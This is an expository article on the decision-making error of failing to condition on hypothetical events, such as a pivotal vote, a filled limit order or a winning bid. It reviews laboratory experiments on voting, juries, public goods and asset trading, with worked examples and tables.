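# Failing to condition on hypothetical events: evidence and explanations

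## What it means to condition on an event not yet observed

Failing to condition on hypothetical events is an error in decision making. People who make it neglect what an event would reveal while the event is only a possibility, but use that information once the event has happened. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments on voting, trading and auctions, and proposed explanations draw on decision theory and game theory.

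The error matters because many choices have consequences only in some cases. A committee member's vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, meaning the other votes are split so that one more decides the outcome, and that split can be evidence about which option is better. A limit order to buy an asset at or below a stated price leads to a purchase only if somebody is willing to sell at that price, and a willing seller may know something bad about the asset. A bid in an auction wins only if every other bidder, each with some information of their own, was unwilling to bid as much.

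Standard theory advises people in these situations to choose as if the case that matters had already occurred. The reason is arithmetical. Take two actions, a and b, that lead to the same payoff unless some event M occurs. Then

expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b = P(M) × (expected payoff of a given M − expected payoff of b given M).

If P(M) is above zero, the action that is better given M is also better overall, because a small P(M) shrinks the difference between the two actions but cannot reverse it. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, give this argument for voters and point out that it is a shortcut. A voter who compares the payoffs for every possible combination of facts and votes reaches the same answer without thinking about being pivotal. For bids or orders at different prices, M has to include every case in which at least one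 of them would go through.

### A limit order that loses money when it fills

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and a trader who does not know which can place an order to buy it at 40. The order always fills if the asset is worth 0 and fills half the time if it is worth 100. This could happen if the sellers know the value and are always willing to sell a worthless asset, but sell a valuable one only when they need cash.

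A trader who pays 40 for the asset loses 6.7 on average each time the order fills, even though the asset is worth 50 on average. The order always fills when the asset is worthless, which is half of all cases. It fills only half the time when the asset is worth 100, which adds another quarter of all cases. The probability that the asset is good, given a fill, is therefore 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one third, and the mean value given a fill is 33.3.

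The line-by-line method gives the same verdict:

| Value of the asset | Does the order fill? | Probability | Payoff with the order | Payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1/2 | −40 | 0 |
| 100 | Yes | 1/4 | +60 | 0 |
| 100 | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Placing the order loses an average of 5 (−20 + 15 = −5). As the formula requires, this equals the average loss of 6.7 when the order fills, multiplied by the three-quarters chance of a fill. A trader who assumes a value of 50 would expect to gain 7.5 per order.

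How much a fill should lower the trader's estimate depends on the sellers. If an order for the good asset fills with probability q, the mean value given a fill is 100q/(1 + q). If q = 1, the sellers sell whatever the value, so a fill carries no information and 50 is the right estimate. The order at 40 breaks even on average at q = 2/3 and loses money below that. A trader who uses 50 when q is lower than 1 may know how the sellers behave but fail to apply that knowledge to the case in which the order fills, the only case where money changes hands. Experimenters often compare real choices with this naive benchmark, which is what someone would choose using only private information and inferring nothing from the price or from what others do.

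### States, best responses and the winner's curse

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. Other people's actions are relevant when they affect the payoff, so in the trading example "the asset is worth 100 and nobody sells" is a state, while "the asset is worth 100" is incomplete. A contingency, which Savage calls an "event", is any set of states. For example, "the order fills" is a contingency made up of the first two rows of the table. An event is hypothetical for people who must reason about it without knowing whether it has occurred, and observed for people who know before they choose that it has.

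A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given how the others behave. Against the sellers above, the best response is to place no order at 40. The definition still applies when the others make mistakes, and the best response then takes those mistakes into account.

Bidders in an auction have a common value when the object is worth the same to all of them, though each has different information about its worth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), written for the award to the auction theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, illustrates this with companies that bid for the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The amount of oil is the same whoever wins, but each company has its own geological tests and would revise its estimate if it could see a rival's. With private values, one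 person's valuation has no bearing on anybody else's. In a shorter account of the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity.

In a common-value auction, the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average. The winner's curse is the loss made by bidders who ignore that winning is bad news about the object's value. Esponda and Vespa describe what these bidders fail to infer when their rivals all follow a rule β under which a better private signal leads to a higher bid. Someone who wins with a bid of b should conclude that every rival's signal was below β⁻¹(b), the signal at which the rule prescribes a bid of b. Bidders need to draw this conclusion before they bid, when winning is still hypothetical.

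### "Look before you leap"

Standard decision theory does not distinguish between hypothetical and observed events, and Savage designed it that way. His 1954 book, which supplied the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, treats a whole plan as a single decision. In one of his examples, a person making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, and having toast if that ruins the omelet, counts as one act, chosen before anyone touches the egg. Savage summed up this view in the proverb "Look before you leap", which he contrasted with the proverb that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. Acts and events are timeless in his theory because the plan already provides for every case. A trader who plans properly therefore takes account of what a fill would reveal when placing the order.

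Savage did not think that anybody could live by this principle. Taken to its extreme, it would require people to choose one policy for the rest of their lives that accounts for everything they do not know, a task he described as "not even remotely resembled by human possibility". He thought people could not follow it fully even when planning a picnic. He recommended it for "small worlds", simplified problems in which a person can consider everything before acting, but admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing them.

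This concession does not excuse the trader. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes a small world to be one in which people can examine in advance every bridge they might have to cross, and he counts games as small worlds almost by definition. The limit order has only three possible states and two available actions, so it cannot be hard for the same reason as the picnic, which has too many cases to plan for. Savage offered his axioms mainly as a norm for policing his own decisions and knew that people often depart from them, so evidence of such departures does not refute him. The question for experimenters is what people do instead. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, suggest that people overlook what a pivotal vote, a filled order or a winning bid implies while it is hypothetical, but adjust sensibly when they see it happen.

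### Telling this failure apart from other mistakes

A bad choice alone is weak evidence for that suggestion. Our trader might place the losing order because of an inability to update probabilities, a belief that sellers act at random, or enjoyment of gambling. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, a survey of the experiments, therefore define the failure by comparing two presentations of the same problem. A person shows a failure of contingent thinking if she chooses optimally when the presentation helps her focus on all the relevant contingencies, but not in the standard presentation, which offers no such help. Relevant contingencies are those in which different choices can have different consequences. The experimenter can help by changing the wording or by letting the person see that the event has occurred.

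With the second kind of help, the seller in the limit order example would move first. If the seller is willing to sell at 40, the trader hears of the offer and accepts or refuses it; if not, the trader has nothing to decide. In both versions the trader chooses between buying whenever a purchase is possible and never buying, and each policy has the same payoff in each state. The two versions are therefore strategically equivalent, and standard theory predicts the same behaviour in both. Experimenters call the version where the event is unknown at the time of choice the simultaneous treatment, and the one where it is known the sequential treatment.

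Suppose that a trader places the order in the simultaneous treatment but refuses the offer in the sequential one. To refuse for good reason, the trader must have seen that a seller's willingness to sell at 40 is bad news. Such a trader can draw the inference, believes that sellers' actions carry information, and does not want the gamble for its own sake. Niederle and Vespa rule out other explanations in the same way for a voting experiment, in which about three quarters of the participants voted optimally when they knew that they were pivotal, but only about a fifth did when they did not know. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), the published report of that experiment, attributes the mistakes to difficulty with hypothetical events rather than actual ones.

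The comparison depends on the two versions of the problem being equivalent, which can take some care to arrange. In *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2018) had traders buy or sell an asset at one of two possible prices. A trader who sees the price first can follow any of four policies, including the odd one of selling at the low price and buying at the high one. An ordinary limit order cannot express that policy, so they let traders in the simultaneous treatment, who ordered before seeing the price, reverse their orders. Few used this option, but without it the two sets of strategies would not have matched. Even then, they note, the claim that a rational trader would act identically in both treatments rests on the assumptions of subjective utility theory.

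Equivalence between auction formats can easily fail. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, and the Academy reports William Vickrey's result that this format is strategically equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. He also found that, under private values, an ascending auction is equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This second equivalence fails with a common value and three or more bidders, because bidders in an ascending auction can adjust when they see rivals drop out, which sealed bidders cannot do. Better results in the ascending auction might then reflect extra information as well as easier reasoning.

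Success in the sequential treatment is also hard to interpret, because revealing an event both makes it real and removes the other cases from view. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) separated these two changes in an experiment with no strategic element. A computer picked one of two bags of coloured balls at random and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated the probability that it had picked each bag. Some saw the ball's colour first, others said what they would believe if it were, for instance, blue, and a third group answered this hypothetical question for both colours side by side. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a blue ball should be the same in all three conditions. Yet participants who supposed a single colour were on average more than 50% further from the correct answer than those who saw it, and they moved their estimates too little. Those who considered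 both colours together were about a third further from the correct answer than those who saw the ball.

The question told participants in the single-colour group which event to consider, yet they still drew weaker conclusions from a supposed ball than others drew from a real one. The trader with the limit order could therefore make two different mistakes, and the sequential treatment corrects both at once. Traders might never think about the fill, or they might think about it but lower their estimate of the asset's value too little, for example from 50 to 45 when the correct figure is 33.3. To distinguish these mistakes, an experiment has to direct people to the right event without revealing whether it has occurred.

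## Experiments on voting and public goods

Voting is a good way to test whether people can reason about an event that may not have happened. The event that matters, a split among the other voters, is easy to describe, and a voter cannot change how likely it is, whereas a bidder can increase the chance of winning by bidding more. Esponda and Vespa used these features to design a voting problem in which the usual excuses for a bad vote do not apply.

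### One participant and two computers

In each round, a participant knows how many of the ten balls in a jar are red and how many are blue. Software picks one ball at random without showing it. The participant and two computers each vote Red or Blue, and the participant earns $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour and nothing otherwise.

The computers vote according to a rule that depends on the ball's true colour and is shown on the participant's screen. If the ball is red, both computers vote Red. If it is blue, each computer independently votes Blue with probability q and Red otherwise. The participant knows q but not the votes. Esponda and Vespa varied the number of red balls from one to nine and used five values of q from 0.1 to 0.9, giving 45 combinations, one per round. In some rounds they swapped the colours in the rule, so that a participant who always voted for the same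 colour would not be mistaken for a good reasoner. The description below uses the unswapped rule.

Take a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, and let q be one half. Only four states are possible:

| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | Payoff from voting Red | Payoff from voting Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both Red | 0.70 | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | Both Red | 0.075 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | One Red, one Blue | 0.15 | $0 | $2 |
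| Blue | Both Blue | 0.075 | $2 | $2 |

The participant's vote changes the payoff only in the third row, where the ball is blue. Voting Blue therefore earns $1.85 on average and voting Red earns $1.55. The 30-cent difference is the 0.15 chance of a split multiplied by the $2 prize. A participant who follows the naive benchmark looks only at the jar, sees seven red balls out of ten, and votes Red.

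In an ordinary committee, a voter has to guess how the other members vote and reason about probabilities to work out what a split implies. Here the participant can read the rule, and a split occurs only if the ball is blue, whatever the value of q. Voting Blue is also at least as good as voting Red in every row of the table. Odd beliefs about the other voters, errors with Bayes' rule and attitudes to risk therefore cannot justify a vote for Red.

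### Voting with and without sight of the other votes

Few participants worked out how to vote optimally when they could not see the computers' votes. Esponda and Vespa counted people as voting optimally once all their remaining votes were right. About 10% did so from the first round, and 19% of the 60 participants who received no feedback did so by round 40. The participants then advised another person, with money at stake, on how to vote in two further situations, and 22% recommended the right colour both times.

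A separate group of 58 people learned the colour of the ball, all the votes and their own payoff after every round. By round 40, 47% were voting optimally, and 50% gave the right advice. Those who worked out the answer rarely voted wrongly afterwards, and all of them could explain it correctly in writing. They seem to have had an insight, since people who were gradually shifting towards the more profitable colour would have kept making mistakes.

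Another 58 participants, in the sequential treatment, saw how the computers had voted before casting their own votes. In the published comparison, which Ward (2019) gives in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, 78% of participants failed to vote optimally when they could not see the computers' votes, compared with only 24% when they could. The sequential group had no feedback and little relevant practice. In the first 45 rounds, the median participant was pivotal seven times, and only once in a round where the jar pointed to the wrong colour.

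The next stage of the sequential treatment bears on the two mistakes the limit-order trader might make: never thinking about the event, or thinking about it and concluding too little. Participants recommended votes to a partner who would later face another 45 rounds. For each round, the experimenters named one case, usually that the computers had voted differently, and the recommendation took effect only if that case arose. The split was therefore still hypothetical when participants made their recommendations. By the end of this stage, about 80% were consistently recommending the right colour for a split.

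Finally, Esponda and Vespa asked the same people to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21% gave the right advice, about 55 percentage points below their earlier performance. By then they had 93 rounds of experience with the computers' rules, and most had shown dozens of times that they knew what a split meant.

The recommendations suggest that participants' main difficulty was finding the relevant case, since most drew the right conclusion from a split vote once somebody had mentioned it. This result is more favourable than that of Aina and colleagues, whose participants drew weaker conclusions from a ball they only imagined than from one they saw. But a split vote in the voting experiment reveals the ball's colour with certainty, which makes it harder for participants to adjust their beliefs too little.

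Low stakes probably don't explain the fall. A blind vote seldom changes the result. With seven red balls and q at 0.9, it does so about 5% of the time, so a wrong vote costs about 11 cents on average. But participants still got the recommendation for a split right, even though it was worth equally little because it took effect only if the partner's computers disagreed.

### Hints that participants understood but did not use

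Participants in the simultaneous treatment also answered two questions about the steps of the argument, for $3 each. The wording is in the appendix to the published article (Esponda and Vespa, in *Online Appendix for “Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory”*). Participants first had to give the probability that the ball is blue if one computer votes Red and the other Blue, with q at one half. In the second question, they had to say whether their vote could change the majority's colour if the ball is red. They voted in four more rounds after each question.

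Correct answers to the two questions together gave the whole solution, but answering the questions hardly affected how participants voted. Of the 118 participants with and without feedback, 76 had not voted optimally at the advice stage. Half of these 76 answered the first question correctly, but only one of them voted optimally in the next four rounds. Sixty-two of the 76 correctly answered that their vote could not matter if the ball was red, but only five of them began to vote optimally.

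Between them, the unsuccessful voters made both of the trader's mistakes. Half could not say what a split implied, even when asked to suppose one. The other half could, but went on voting as before. Poor updating of probabilities cannot by itself explain this second group's votes, since they had just updated correctly.

A full explanation helped more. It explained step by step that a red ball makes both computers vote Red, so the participant's vote can matter only if the ball is blue, and the participant should therefore vote Blue. The share voting optimally in the next four rounds rose from 28% to 57% among those without feedback, and from 52% to 62% among those with it. In the first of these rounds, which repeated the example from the explanation, about 75% voted correctly. Many of them failed when the colours switched, so they had probably learned which colour to choose without learning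 why.

Misunderstood instructions cannot account for much of this. Esponda and Vespa paid participants for correct answers to questions about the instructions, and about 90% answered correctly on their first or second try. The changing jars and rules do not seem to be the cause either. In another treatment, 59 people faced the same problem 45 times, with seven red balls and q at one half, and could see feedback and a full record of past rounds. By round 40, 49% were voting optimally, almost the same share as when the jar and the rule varied. In a later experiment, reported in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2024), Esponda and Vespa reworded the problem to focus people on the states in which their vote matters.

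### Following the jar or following the computers

Most of the people who voted badly were not choosing at random. Some voted for the colour with more balls in the jar, which Esponda and Vespa call sincere voting and which matches the naive benchmark. Others paid attention to the computers but used what they knew in the wrong way: they voted for whichever colour a computer was more likely to choose. If the jar holds r red balls, a computer votes Red with probability

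r/10 + (1 − q)(1 − r/10).

Esponda and Vespa noticed this "conforming" pattern when a participant wrote the formula out as advice.

A voter who conforms can do worse than one who ignores the computers. Suppose the jar has four red balls and six blue ones, and q is 0.1. A sincere voter chooses Blue, which happens to be right. Each computer votes Red with probability 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94, so a conforming voter chooses Red and loses the prize whenever the computers split.

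By round 40, 79 participants in the two simultaneous groups were still not voting optimally. In rounds where voting sincerely and conforming to the computers' most likely vote meant the same choice, 67 of them made that choice at least 90% of the time. In rounds where the two differed, some participants mostly voted sincerely, some mostly conformed, and others switched between the two. The conforming voters had noticed that the computers' behaviour mattered and could calculate with it, but they used it to predict the most likely vote instead of working out what the ball must be if their own vote was to count.

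A further treatment shows that the error occurs even when the other voters know nothing about the ball. Esponda and Vespa changed the payoff so that participants earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the ball, and they gave the computers rules that ignored its colour. The first computer voted Red with probability q. The second voted Red with probability q if the first had voted Red, and always voted Red if the first had voted Blue. At least one computer therefore always voted Red. A participant could improve the chance of a match only by voting Blue, which helped if the ball was blue and both computers had voted Red.

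Of the 61 people who faced this problem, 36% were voting optimally by round 40. The share rose to 47% at the advice stage, mostly because a few people gave the right advice for the wrong reasons, and to 51% after a full explanation. These participants did somewhat better than those in the original treatment without feedback, but about half still went wrong after reading the solution. They failed to work out which combinations of votes were possible and in which of those their own vote could change the outcome. Their mistakes cannot have come from failing to see that others knew more about the ball than they did, since the computers knew nothing about it.

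### Earlier jury experiments

These results surprised some readers because earlier experiments on juries seemed to show that people vote with great sophistication. The standard version of those experiments comes from *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000). The experimenters assign a group either a red jar, with seven red balls and three blue ones, or a blue jar, with three red and seven blue. Each member privately draws one ball, puts it back, and votes on which jar the group has. Under a unanimity rule, the group chooses red only if every member votes for it.

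A member with a blue ball might then have good reason to vote red. In a group of three, the vote matters only if the other two both vote red. If they vote for the colour they drew, they must hold two red balls against the member's single blue one, and the chance that the jar is red is 70%. But if everybody reasons in this way, a red vote is no longer proof of a red ball. Let s be the probability that a member with a blue ball votes red, and suppose that members with a red ball always do. Each of the others then votes red with probability 0.7 + 0.3s if the jar is red and 0.3 + 0.7s if it is blue. A member with a blue ball is indifferent between the two votes when

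0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)²,

which gives s ≈ 0.31. This is the equilibrium, in which each member's behaviour is a best response to that of the others.

Ward collects the results of this experiment and of a similar one by Goeree and Yariv (2011):

| Experiment | Group size | Red votes needed | Members with a blue ball who voted red | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 6% | 0% |
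| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 36% | 31% |
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 21% | 0% |
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 48% | 65% |
| Goeree and Yariv | 9 | 5 | 7% | 0% |
| Goeree and Yariv | 9 | 7 | 24% | 31% |
| Goeree and Yariv | 9 | 9 | 39% | 77% |

Participants voted against the color of their own ball more often when the rule required more red votes, as the theory predicts. In groups of three, the rate was close to the prediction, but in larger groups under unanimity it was much lower than predicted.

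In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) studied abstention in groups of seven. Only some members received information about which of two options was better. Computers also cast up to four votes for one option regardless of the facts. Uninformed members often abstained, which left the decision to those who knew more. When the computers did cast votes, uninformed members tended to vote for the other option, cancelling them out. Both responses are right for a voter who considers when an uninformed vote would matter.

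Esponda and Vespa reply that these experiments tested two things at once, whether people condition on being pivotal and whether they have correct beliefs about how others vote. Without assuming correct beliefs, we can infer little from the votes about whether people condition. In the group of three under unanimity, a member with a blue ball should vote red if they expect s to be below 0.31 and blue if they expect it to be above, so either vote is a best response to some belief. People may also have simpler motives. A single blue vote decides the outcome under unanimity, and a member who dislikes that responsibility might vote red without making any inference. For abstention, Esponda and Vespa cite Morton and Tyran's (2011) argument that people leave decisions to the better informed out of habit or social norm.

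This reply removes the contradiction but does not show that the earlier voters were naive. Another jury experiment also fits less well with a sharp difference between hypothetical and observed events. Ali and colleagues (2008) had members vote one after another under unanimity, so later voters could see whether everybody before them had voted red. According to Ward, members with a blue ball voted red somewhat more often than in the simultaneous version, but the difference was smaller than Esponda and Vespa's results would suggest. Members had less to gain from seeing the votes, however, because many people already voted red in the simultaneous version, and a human's red vote is weaker evidence than a split between Esponda and Vespa's computers.

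### A jury with known voters

Ward tested the jury problem with and without uncertainty about how the other members would vote. In groups of five, 220 Columbia students played five versions of the problem, with 15 rounds of each and feedback after every round. When the other four members were people and the rule was unanimity, 78% of participants voted in a way that some reasonable belief about the others could justify. Ward then replaced the other members with four computers that always voted for the colour they drew, and told participants so. The participant's vote then mattered only if all four computers had drawn red balls. In that case, the chance of a red jar was 93% even if the participant had drawn a blue ball, so the best policy was to vote red every time.

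Only 39% voted red in all 15 rounds, about half the share whose votes had looked justifiable in the human groups. Esponda and Vespa were therefore right that beliefs about others can make naive voters look sophisticated. But participants improved with experience. Among those who had already played the unanimity game with people, 62% voted red every time in the last seven rounds, compared with 22% in Esponda and Vespa's treatment without feedback and 50% in their treatment with it.

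In another version, the four computers voted for the colour they had not drawn. Four red votes now meant four blue balls, and the best policy was to vote blue every time. The inference was mathematically as hard as before, but only 14% of participants followed this policy throughout, and 25% did so in the last seven rounds. About 38% voted against the colour of their own ball more often when this was a mistake than when it was right, compared with 15% when the computers voted normally.

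In the earlier unanimity games, 111 participants always voted red once they were experienced. Thirty of them kept doing so when it had become the worst policy available. Some of them may never have thought about being pivotal, and voted red to avoid blocking the group's choice or because the rule seemed to call for red votes. Others may have thought about the right event but misread it. Ward takes the results as a sign that people can make mistakes in extracting information from an event, as well as fail to consider it. The design does not separate these possibilities, because no participant saw the reversed votes before voting. This version also always came after the normal one, so some people may have been voting out of habit.

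In a third version with computers, participants could either draw a ball and have the software vote for its colour, or give up the ball and vote as they liked. Since the computers again voted for the colours they drew, the best policy was to give up the ball and vote red. Of the participants, 53% did so in all 15 rounds, including 82% of those who, once experienced, had always voted red in the earlier unanimity games. These voters were at least confident enough to decline free information. However, people who voted red only to avoid blocking the group would have made the same choice.

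Ward also suspects that the computers in Esponda and Vespa's experiment confused people, because no sensible human would vote Red after seeing a blue ball. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, participants voted Blue only 27% of the time when the jar was mostly red. They also voted Red 22% of the time when the jar was mostly blue, which reasoning about pivotal votes cannot justify. The strange rule may well have lowered overall performance, but it does not explain the gap between the two treatments, since participants in the sequential treatment faced the same rule and most handled it well. Conforming voters would also cast some of the unjustifiable Red votes, because a low q makes the computers likely to vote Red even when most of the balls are blue.

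The same 220 people also did a bidding task that required them to consider what it would mean if their bid succeeded. If both tasks depended on a single skill in hypothetical reasoning, people who voted well should also have bid well. Ward found little evidence of this relation.

### Knowing how many others are informed

Ou and Tyson, in *The Concreteness of Social Knowledge and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, made a different fact observable. Groups of five voted on two options, one of which was better for everybody. A computer added two partisan votes, which could both go to the better option, both go to the worse one, or split between them. Each member had a 70% chance of being an expert, who learned which option was better and how the partisan votes were cast. Members stated the most they would pay, up to 100 points, for their vote to count. The software then drew a cost at random.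 Members who had offered at least that much paid the cost and had their vote counted, while the others' votes did not count. Each member earned 100 points more if the group chose the better option than if it chose the worse one.

Half of the 120 participants also learned how many experts their group had. This reduced the average amount experts were willing to pay from 40.3 points to 24.9, and the share of correct group decisions fell from 76% to 64%.

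Standard theory also predicts a fall, from 17.2 to 7.8, because the two conditions give voters different information and are not strategically equivalent. The theory does much worse on the details. When the partisan votes cancel out and the uninformed abstain, an expert's vote helps only if no other expert's vote counts. In that case, it turns a coin toss into a sure success, which is worth 50 points. With M experts who all pay up to c, the equilibrium is

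c = 50 × (1 − c/100)^(M−1),

which gives 50 points for a lone expert, 33 for each of two, and 20 for each of five. The experts who knew their number offered 23, 30 and 28 points in these cases, and Ou and Tyson found no significant response to the number overall, though few groups had only one expert.

Experts also paid to vote when their votes were very unlikely to matter. When both partisan votes supported the better option, an expert's vote could change the result only if uninformed members voted the other way, which they almost never did. Experts then still offered 21 points to vote if they did not know how many experts there were, and 14 if they did. Some may have felt a duty to vote.

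These results differ from those of Esponda and Vespa's experiment, in which people used a fact well once they had seen it. But the fact that Ou and Tyson revealed was less useful. A voter who knows there are three other experts still has to imagine whether any of their votes will count, so being pivotal remained a hypothetical event for most voters in both conditions.

### Contributions to a public good

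An expert who pays to vote is in much the same position as someone who contributes to a public good, which benefits every member of a group whoever pays for it. If the good's value is uncertain, the contributor faces the same inference problem as a voter. Suppose three neighbours are considering a project that goes ahead if at least one of them pays. Each has a private report on whether the project is worthwhile, and each report is right 70% of the time. If two of them pay only when their reports are favourable, the third neighbour's payment decides whether the project goes ahead only when both of those reports are unfavourable. In that case, even if the third neighbour's own report is favourable, there is only a 30% chance that the project is worthwhile. A neighbour who overlooks this will rely on the 70% suggested by the favourable report alone.

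Calford and Cason (2024) compared a static three-player public-good problem with a dynamic version in which players could learn from what others had already done. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, report that groups provided the good at a rate closer to equilibrium in the dynamic version. They place this result alongside Esponda and Vespa's because in both experiments people have to infer what others know from what others do, and they do it better when they can see the actions. The public-good comparison is harder to interpret because people who can act at different times may also wait to see what others do. A provision rate closer to equilibrium could therefore reflect changes in timing as well as better inference.

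## Experiments on trading at a price not yet known

Ngangoué and Weizsäcker avoided the timing problem of the public-good experiment by using a market in which traders act at a fixed time and cannot influence the price they pay.

### A market with two possible prices

The asset is worth 40 or 220, with equal probability. Two traders each receive a private signal between 0 and 1. A signal of s means the asset is worth 220 with probability s, so a trader with no other information should value it at 40 + 180s.

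The first trader faces a random price, p₁, between 40 and 220, which carries no information about the asset. Before seeing p₁, the trader submits a limit order, which buys one unit if p₁ is at or below the limit and sells one unit otherwise. Every trader must trade, and the experimenter takes the other side.

The second trader knows p₁ but not whether the first trader bought or sold. The second trader's own price depends on this:

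p₂ = (220 + p₁)/2 if the first trader bought,

p₂ = (40 + p₁)/2 if the first trader sold.

Participants knew this rule, and they knew that it sets p₂ to what a market maker would expect the asset to be worth after seeing the first trader's action, assuming that the first trader was rational. A high p₂ is therefore good news about the asset. In the simultaneous treatment, the second trader submits a limit order before learning p₂. In the sequential treatment, the second trader sees p₂ and then buys or sells.

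Once p₁ is known, p₂ can take only two values. A trader who sets a limit above both buys at either price, one who sets it below both sells at either, and one who sets it between them buys only at the low price. Traders can also place reversed orders, which buy only at the high price. These four options are the same as those of a trader who sees the price, so the two treatments are strategically equivalent. About 15% of orders in the simultaneous treatment were reversed, although a rational trader would never place such an order.

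Suppose p₁ is 130. The second trader's price will be 175 if the first trader bought and 85 if the first trader sold. A rational first trader buys at 130 only with a signal of at least one half. The chance of such a signal is three quarters if the asset is worth 220 and one quarter if it is worth 40. A price of 175 therefore means the odds are three to one that the asset is worth 220.

If the second trader has a signal of 0.6 and follows the naive benchmark, he values the asset at 40 + 180 × 0.6 = 148, so he buys at 85 but sells at 175. The correct calculation for a price of 175 combines the signal's odds of 0.6 to 0.4 with the price's odds of three to one. This gives odds of 4.5 to one, or a probability of 82%, and a value of 187. The trader should therefore buy at 175, which gains 12 on average, whereas selling loses 12. A price of 85 suggests a low value, but the asset is still worth 100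 on average, so the trader should buy at that price too. The correct limit is therefore 175 or more, compared with the naive limit of 148.

If first traders were always rational, p₂ would already reflect everything their actions revealed. Second traders could then ignore p₂, buying with a signal above one half and selling with one below. But the first traders made mistakes, so Ngangoué and Weizsäcker used the best response to what those traders actually did. This best response requires a somewhat stronger signal to buy at a high price.

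### What second traders did

The main experiment involved 144 students in Berlin, half in each treatment. They kept the same role for 20 rounds and learned the asset's value and their own profit after each one. The naive benchmark and the best response implied different trades in only about one in six of the second traders' decisions. The table shows the share of those decisions that matched the naive benchmark in the main experiment and two variations.

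| Version | Price unknown when choosing | Price known when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Main treatments | 38% | 19% |
| Weak private signals | 44% | 22% |
| No human first trader | 45% | 18% |

All three gaps are statistically significant at the 1% level. The behaviour behind the first gap is clearest among second traders with signals between 0.4 and 0.6, who had little information besides the price. When the price was below 130, they bought 68% of the time if they had not seen it and 37% if they had. When it was above 130, they bought 28% of the time if they had not seen it and 48% if they had. Traders who had to imagine the price tended to treat a low price as a bargain and a high price as a chance to sell.

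Even in the simultaneous treatment, 62% of the disputed decisions matched the best response, but this does not mean that most traders learned from the price. First traders overreacted to their private signals across the experiment. A second trader who overreacts to a signal of 0.6 might value the asset at more than 175 and buy it without learning anything from the price. On average, second traders in the simultaneous treatment submitted much the same orders as first traders, who had nothing to learn from their price.

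Ngangoué and Weizsäcker tried to separate the two influences by estimating how much weight second traders gave to each piece of information:

estimated odds that the asset is worth 220 = (odds from the signal)^β × (odds from the price)^α.

A rational trader has α = β = 1, and a naive trader has β = 1 but α = 0. In the combined data from all three versions, α was 0.60 when traders did not know the price and 1.85 when they did. The 0.60 is clearly above zero, though the evidence that it is below 1 is weak (p = 0.09 in a one-sided test). Traders who did not know the price therefore extracted some information from it, though they gave their own signals far too much weight (β = 2.54). Ellis and Spiegler go a little too far when they say that traders do not extract information from the hypothetical price.

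The figure of 1.85 is also a mistake, in the opposite direction. If the second trader has an uninformative signal of 0.5 and the price is 175, the correct estimate of the asset's value is also 175, provided the first trader was rational. The estimated weights imply that the second trader would value the asset at about 159 when he has to imagine this price and about 199 when he sees it. Seeing the price made traders respond to it more strongly, but in this example it did not make them more accurate.

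The raw data show this overreaction, but the share of naive decisions cannot measure it because it covers only cases where a naive trader would make a mistake. In the version with no human first trader, someone with a signal between 0.2 and 0.4 should always sell at a price above 130. In these cases, those who had not seen the price bought 9% of the time, and those who had seen it bought 39%.

### Weak signals and an automated price

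Traders might neglect the price because they already feel well enough informed. To test this, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker ran a version in which the second trader's signal always left the probability that the asset was worth 220 between 40% and 60%. This made the price a much better source of information than the signal. Second traders departed from the naive benchmark in both treatments. But the gap between the treatments was slightly larger than before, so having little to learn from the price cannot explain the gap.

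Second traders might also doubt that the first trader's action meant anything, so another version replaced the first trader with an extra signal about the asset. The market maker received this signal, which was designed to be as informative as a rational first trader's action, and set the price by the same rule. The gap was again at least as large, so it does not depend on interpreting another person's behaviour. This agrees with results from Esponda and Vespa's voting problem, where computers cast the other votes.

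Practice made little difference. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the naive share fell significantly only among traders with weak signals who saw the price, from 28% to 17%.

### A single candidate price

A trader who submits a limit order has to consider two prices, while a trader who sees the price has to consider only one. The simultaneous treatment might therefore be harder because it requires more thinking, not because the price is hypothetical.

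In another treatment with 62 participants, the software picked one of the two possible values of p₂ at random and showed it to the second trader, who chose whether to buy or sell at that price. The choice took effect only if the first trader's action led to that price. Otherwise, no trade took place and the second trader earned nothing. The second trader had only one price to consider, as in the sequential treatment, but did not know whether it would occur.

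The naive share was 28%, about halfway between the main treatments' 38% and 19%. Taken at face value, this result means that about half of the gap comes from the number of prices and half from the prices being hypothetical.

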